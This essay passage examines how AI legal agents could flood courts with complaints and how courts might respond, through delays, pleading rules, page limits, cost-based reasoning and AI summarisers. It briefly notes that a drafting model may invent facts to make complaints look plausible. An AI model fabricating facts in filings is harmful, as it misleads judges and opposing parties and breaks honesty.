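Engineers have also put friction back deliberately. In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle describe systems whose designers made them wasteful because the efficient version would have failed to protect a value such as fairness or trust. Their main example is IEX, an American stock exchange that sends every electronic order through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a box about the size of a shoebox. The journey takes 350 millionths of a second. An ordinary investor never notices, but a high-frequency trader may depend on reacting within that time. (High-frequency traders answer that IEX is the one acting unfairly.)

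The iPhone's lock makes a person wait after mistyped passcodes, and the wait grows with each further mistake. The owner loses a few seconds, while a thief who needs to try thousands of codes would have to wait too long to get in. Ohm and Frankle want regulators to study such designs and sometimes require them.

Delays are useful against conduct that is harmful because it is fast. In the invented bank run, where agents empty a bank within a minute of a rumour, pausing large withdrawals for a few hours would give the bank time to show that the rumour was false. Austria similarly allows petrol stations to raise prices only at noon. A delay would help much less with the complaints service, because agents don't get impatient. A month's wait before each complaint would change when the complaints arrived but hardly reduce their number. The wait would also hurt someone who needs a quick decision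 far more than someone who forgot that her agent had complained.

Some systems require work instead of time. To add a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record, a computer must first solve a difficult and otherwise useless mathematical problem, which makes fraud expensive. Computer scientists call this proof of work, and Arbel argues that courts have long relied on something like it.

### Courts that answer volume by shrinking rights

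A detailed complaint is some evidence that the plaintiff believes in her case, because she would be less likely to do the work if she expected to lose. In 2007 and 2009 the US Supreme Court increased that work by requiring federal complaints to state facts that make the claim plausible. Before then, a complaint could survive if any possible facts would support it. According to research that Arbel cites, the change had little effect on filings except among people without lawyers.

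Arbel calls rules of this kind "legal thermostats". When too many cases arrive, judges and legislators tighten a rule until the number falls. After a surge in prisoners' lawsuits in the early 1990s, Congress required prisoners to go through the prison's own complaints procedure before suing. In 2013 the Supreme Court made it harder for employees to prove that an employer had retaliated against them, partly because it feared an easier test would encourage frivolous claims.

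If courts respond to AI in the same way, the claims that people can finally afford to bring may be worth less. In the compensation scheme, legislators could cut the award to £10. Weak complaints would then not be worth filing, because each would bring in 50p on average and the agent charges £1. The 10,000 people with strong complaints would still file, but each would expect £6 instead of £120.

Agents would also get past many of the tightened rules. A model can turn a vague grievance into a well-organised complaint in minutes, and it may invent facts that make the complaint look plausible. Courts might then demand more detail, which agents would also supply. Each new demand would put people who write their own complaints at a greater disadvantage, so this form of proof of work would mainly screen out those who don't use AI.

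Penalties are a better response to invented facts. In *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025), Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, points out that courts can already punish lawyers who fail to take reasonable steps to verify what they file. He would apply the same duty to self-represented litigants, while allowing for how hard it is for them to spot a fabricated citation. He doubts that special bans on AI or certificates about its use would add much. But penalties can't deal with the weak complaints in the scheme, because a truthful complaint with a 5% chance of success isn't baseless. Judges also need time to identify the complaints that are baseless.

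Arbel's history explains how courts have reacted to past surges, but nobody can yet know whether they will react to AI the same way. It is hard to prove why a judge tightened a rule. In the 2007 decision, the court mentioned the enormous cost of gathering evidence for a trial, but judges can dislike weak lawsuits whatever they cost. Arbel says readers should consider his central claim disproven if AI has had no noticeable effect on litigation within five to eight years. The doubling of self-represented federal plaintiffs is early evidence for his claim, though it doesn't establish that AI caused the increase.

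### Saying openly that a rule depends on cost

Michael Abramowicz, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks judges should admit that many rules depend on what justice costs. In *Law's Cost Disease* (2025) he shows that some American rules already adjust to changing costs by themselves. For example, a judge may refuse a request for documents if meeting it would be unduly expensive, so parties should be able to ask for more as software makes searching cheaper. Courts may also consider the cost of a hearing when deciding how much of one the government owes someone before it takes away a benefit. Abramowicz compares these rules to automatic stabilisers such as unemployment benefits, which rise in a recession without a new law.

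Other rules depend on how much work legal review takes, though this reason goes unstated. Courts usually enforce the standard terms in consumer contracts, partly because examining every term for fairness would take too long. Abramowicz suggests that a judge who upholds a harsh term for this reason should say so openly. If examining terms later becomes easy, another judge can use the same reasoning to strike down a similar term. Easier legal review could therefore give people more protection, a possibility that Arbel's thermostats leave out.

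Abramowicz accepts that some rights may need to shrink. Legislators sometimes grant a broad right because they expect people to enforce only part of it. If agents let copyright owners sue over every trivial infringement, he thinks there might be a case for narrowing the right or for letting judges dismiss more claims as too small to matter. Criminal sentences raise the same problem, with more serious consequences. Legislatures have made some sentences longer than they thought necessary so that prosecutors could offer shorter ones in return for guilty pleas. A prosecutor whose AI tools let her take many more cases to trial would have less need to bargain, and defendants could serve terms that few legislators wanted. Judges with discretion over sentences could prevent this, but only if they noticed that prosecutors were no longer bargaining as legislators had expected.

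Abramowicz's approach is better than quiet tightening because it lets courts loosen limits as well as tighten them. If a court says it is limiting a claim because hearing it costs too much, future litigants can challenge that reason once the cost has fallen. They would have no such reason to challenge if the court had reinterpreted the right instead. But the approach relies on judges to admit that money affects their decisions, which he concedes they seem reluctant to do. Judges would also have to find out how much enforcement a legislature expected, and often the legislature never thought about it. He urges courts to begin before AI has changed costs much, because people will be harder to persuade once they know who gains from a new rule.

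### If everyone has an excellent AI lawyer

Some people expect the problem to disappear once everyone has the same tools. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be done "much more fairly and efficiently" than today. The Wall Street Journal published a version of the essay on 28 July 2026.

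A simple model separates these two claims. Economists often use a formula that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose a woman and a company dispute £100,000. She is in the right, so each page she files persuades the judge three times as much as one of the company's. Each side keeps adding pages until another page would cost more than it adds to that side's expected winnings.

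| | Cost per page (hers / the company's) | Her chance of winning | Each side spends | Pages the judge receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the company has AI | £100 / £10 | 23% | £17,750 | 1,950 |
| Both have AI | £10 / £10 | 75% | £18,750 | 3,750 |
| AI gets ten times cheaper | £1 / £1 | 75% | £18,750 | 37,500 |

In the first row, the company files ten pages for each of hers, so her chance is 3 / (3 + 10), or 23%. With equal tools, they file the same number and her chance rises to 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. This model therefore supports Zuckerberg's claim about fairness but not his claim about efficiency. Cheaper pages lead both sides to file more, so they spend as much as before and the judge has far more to read.

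The formula leaves a lot out, including judges who stop reading, but Curl and colleagues describe the same process in real litigation. They distinguish the output of legal work, such as briefs, from the outcome a client wants, such as a settlement. When an outcome depends on being better than the other side, more output from both can leave it unchanged. Their historical example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also multiplied them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by asking for too much or by burying useful pages in irrelevant ones. Large companies reported that their average yearly spending on major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchanged more than a thousand pages for every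 page shown at trial.

That evidence is suggestive at best. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show what digitisation caused, and the companies and defence lawyers who supplied the figures had reasons to complain about cost. Some legal work, such as writing a will, has no opponent, so cheaper drafting should simply save money there.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute makes a different reply to Zuckerberg in *Human-by-Law* (2026), asking what use a superintelligent lawyer is when a human lawyer has to file the motion. Licensing rules and requirements for human approval reserve many acts in law, medicine and aviation for people. Rinehart's example is weaker than this general point, because individuals may file for themselves in American courts, and tens of thousands do so every year. His argument is stronger when he cites research that lawyers help mainly by knowing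 procedures and the people who run them, knowledge that an agent may not get from reading law.

Equal access may not last either. Meta plans to offer a free version and sell additional computing power by auction. The commentator Jeremy Daly objects that an auction gives the most to whoever pays the most. In the model, a company that can buy more or better pages than its opponent for the same money regains some of its old advantage.

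Courts can stop the race by limiting the length of filings. If the judge in the example accepts at most 50 pages from each side, each side spends £500 at £10 a page, and the woman still wins 75% of the time. Arbel considers word limits crude, partly because writing briefly takes time that some people don't have. He adds that AI can get around them because it summarises very well. An agent could therefore fit a weak case into 50 pages, but the limit would still stop both sides from adding more. Curl and colleagues recommend that judges also make more use of neutral experts paid for by both sides, and of independent officials who supervise the exchange of documents.

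Simpler procedure would also help, because an opponent's superb agent is less of a threat when there is little procedure to exploit. Bibas notes that lawyers make a clear difference in formal courts, but the evidence is less clear for informal ones where the judge asks the questions. One California county's small-claims system heard about 5,000 cases a year in a single courtroom, and the average case reached trial 57 days after filing. However, the stakes in small-claims courts are low, and people with more to lose may want the protection of longer procedures.

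### More capacity, and what institutions have adopted

If the new filings are mostly justified, the fairest response is for courts to decide more of them. The obvious way is to hire more people, but Arbel doubts that legislators will pay for it. The American budget for civil legal aid is about $2.7 billion. Moving all of it to the federal courts, which cost $9.4 billion a year, would increase their funding by less than 30%. Curl and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that a tax on companies that finance other people's lawsuits could pay for judges.

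Arbel's main proposal is for courts to use AI software that summarises each document on arrival and answers a judge's questions about it, such as whether a contract mentions a delivery date. He compares this software to a diligent lawyer of middling ability who is always available. The judge would check any answer that mattered, as she would check a clerk's. Arbel doesn't want AI to replace judges, and calls that idea a distraction.

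Caseworkers at the energy service spend about four hours on each of 20,000 complaints a year. If agents refer another 99,000, the same caseworkers will have about 40 minutes for each. Summaries might save half the time, but saving five-sixths of it would probably mean that nobody read most of the evidence. Curl and colleagues think human judgment limits how fast courts can go, and warn against adopting AI merely to keep up with the volume. Tools of this kind therefore work best alongside a measure that reduces the number of very weak complaints, such as the deposit.

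Institutions have started to adopt some of these measures. Curl and colleagues cite an early report that AI is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only on paper. A human arbitrator reviews its decisions. Speed is the easiest result to measure, but a court that decides more cases may also make more mistakes. To check, it would need to compare samples of its decisions with those of judges who worked without the software. Bibas suggests a related trial, in which courts compare motions drafted with and without AI in simple, low-stakes cases.

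The best figures come from two American states that relaxed their rules on who may provide legal services. Arizona lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms, and the number of authorised firms there grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah grants exemptions case by case and received only twenty complaints about providers in total. Its supreme court still tightened the entry requirements after lawyers and business groups objected, and the number of providers fell from 39 to 11. These figures suggest that the change harmed few clients, but they don't show how many people resolved a dispute they would otherwise have dropped. The reform also makes claims easier to bring, so if it succeeds, the courts in those states will have more cases to decide, and changing who may own a law firm doesn't help courts handle them.
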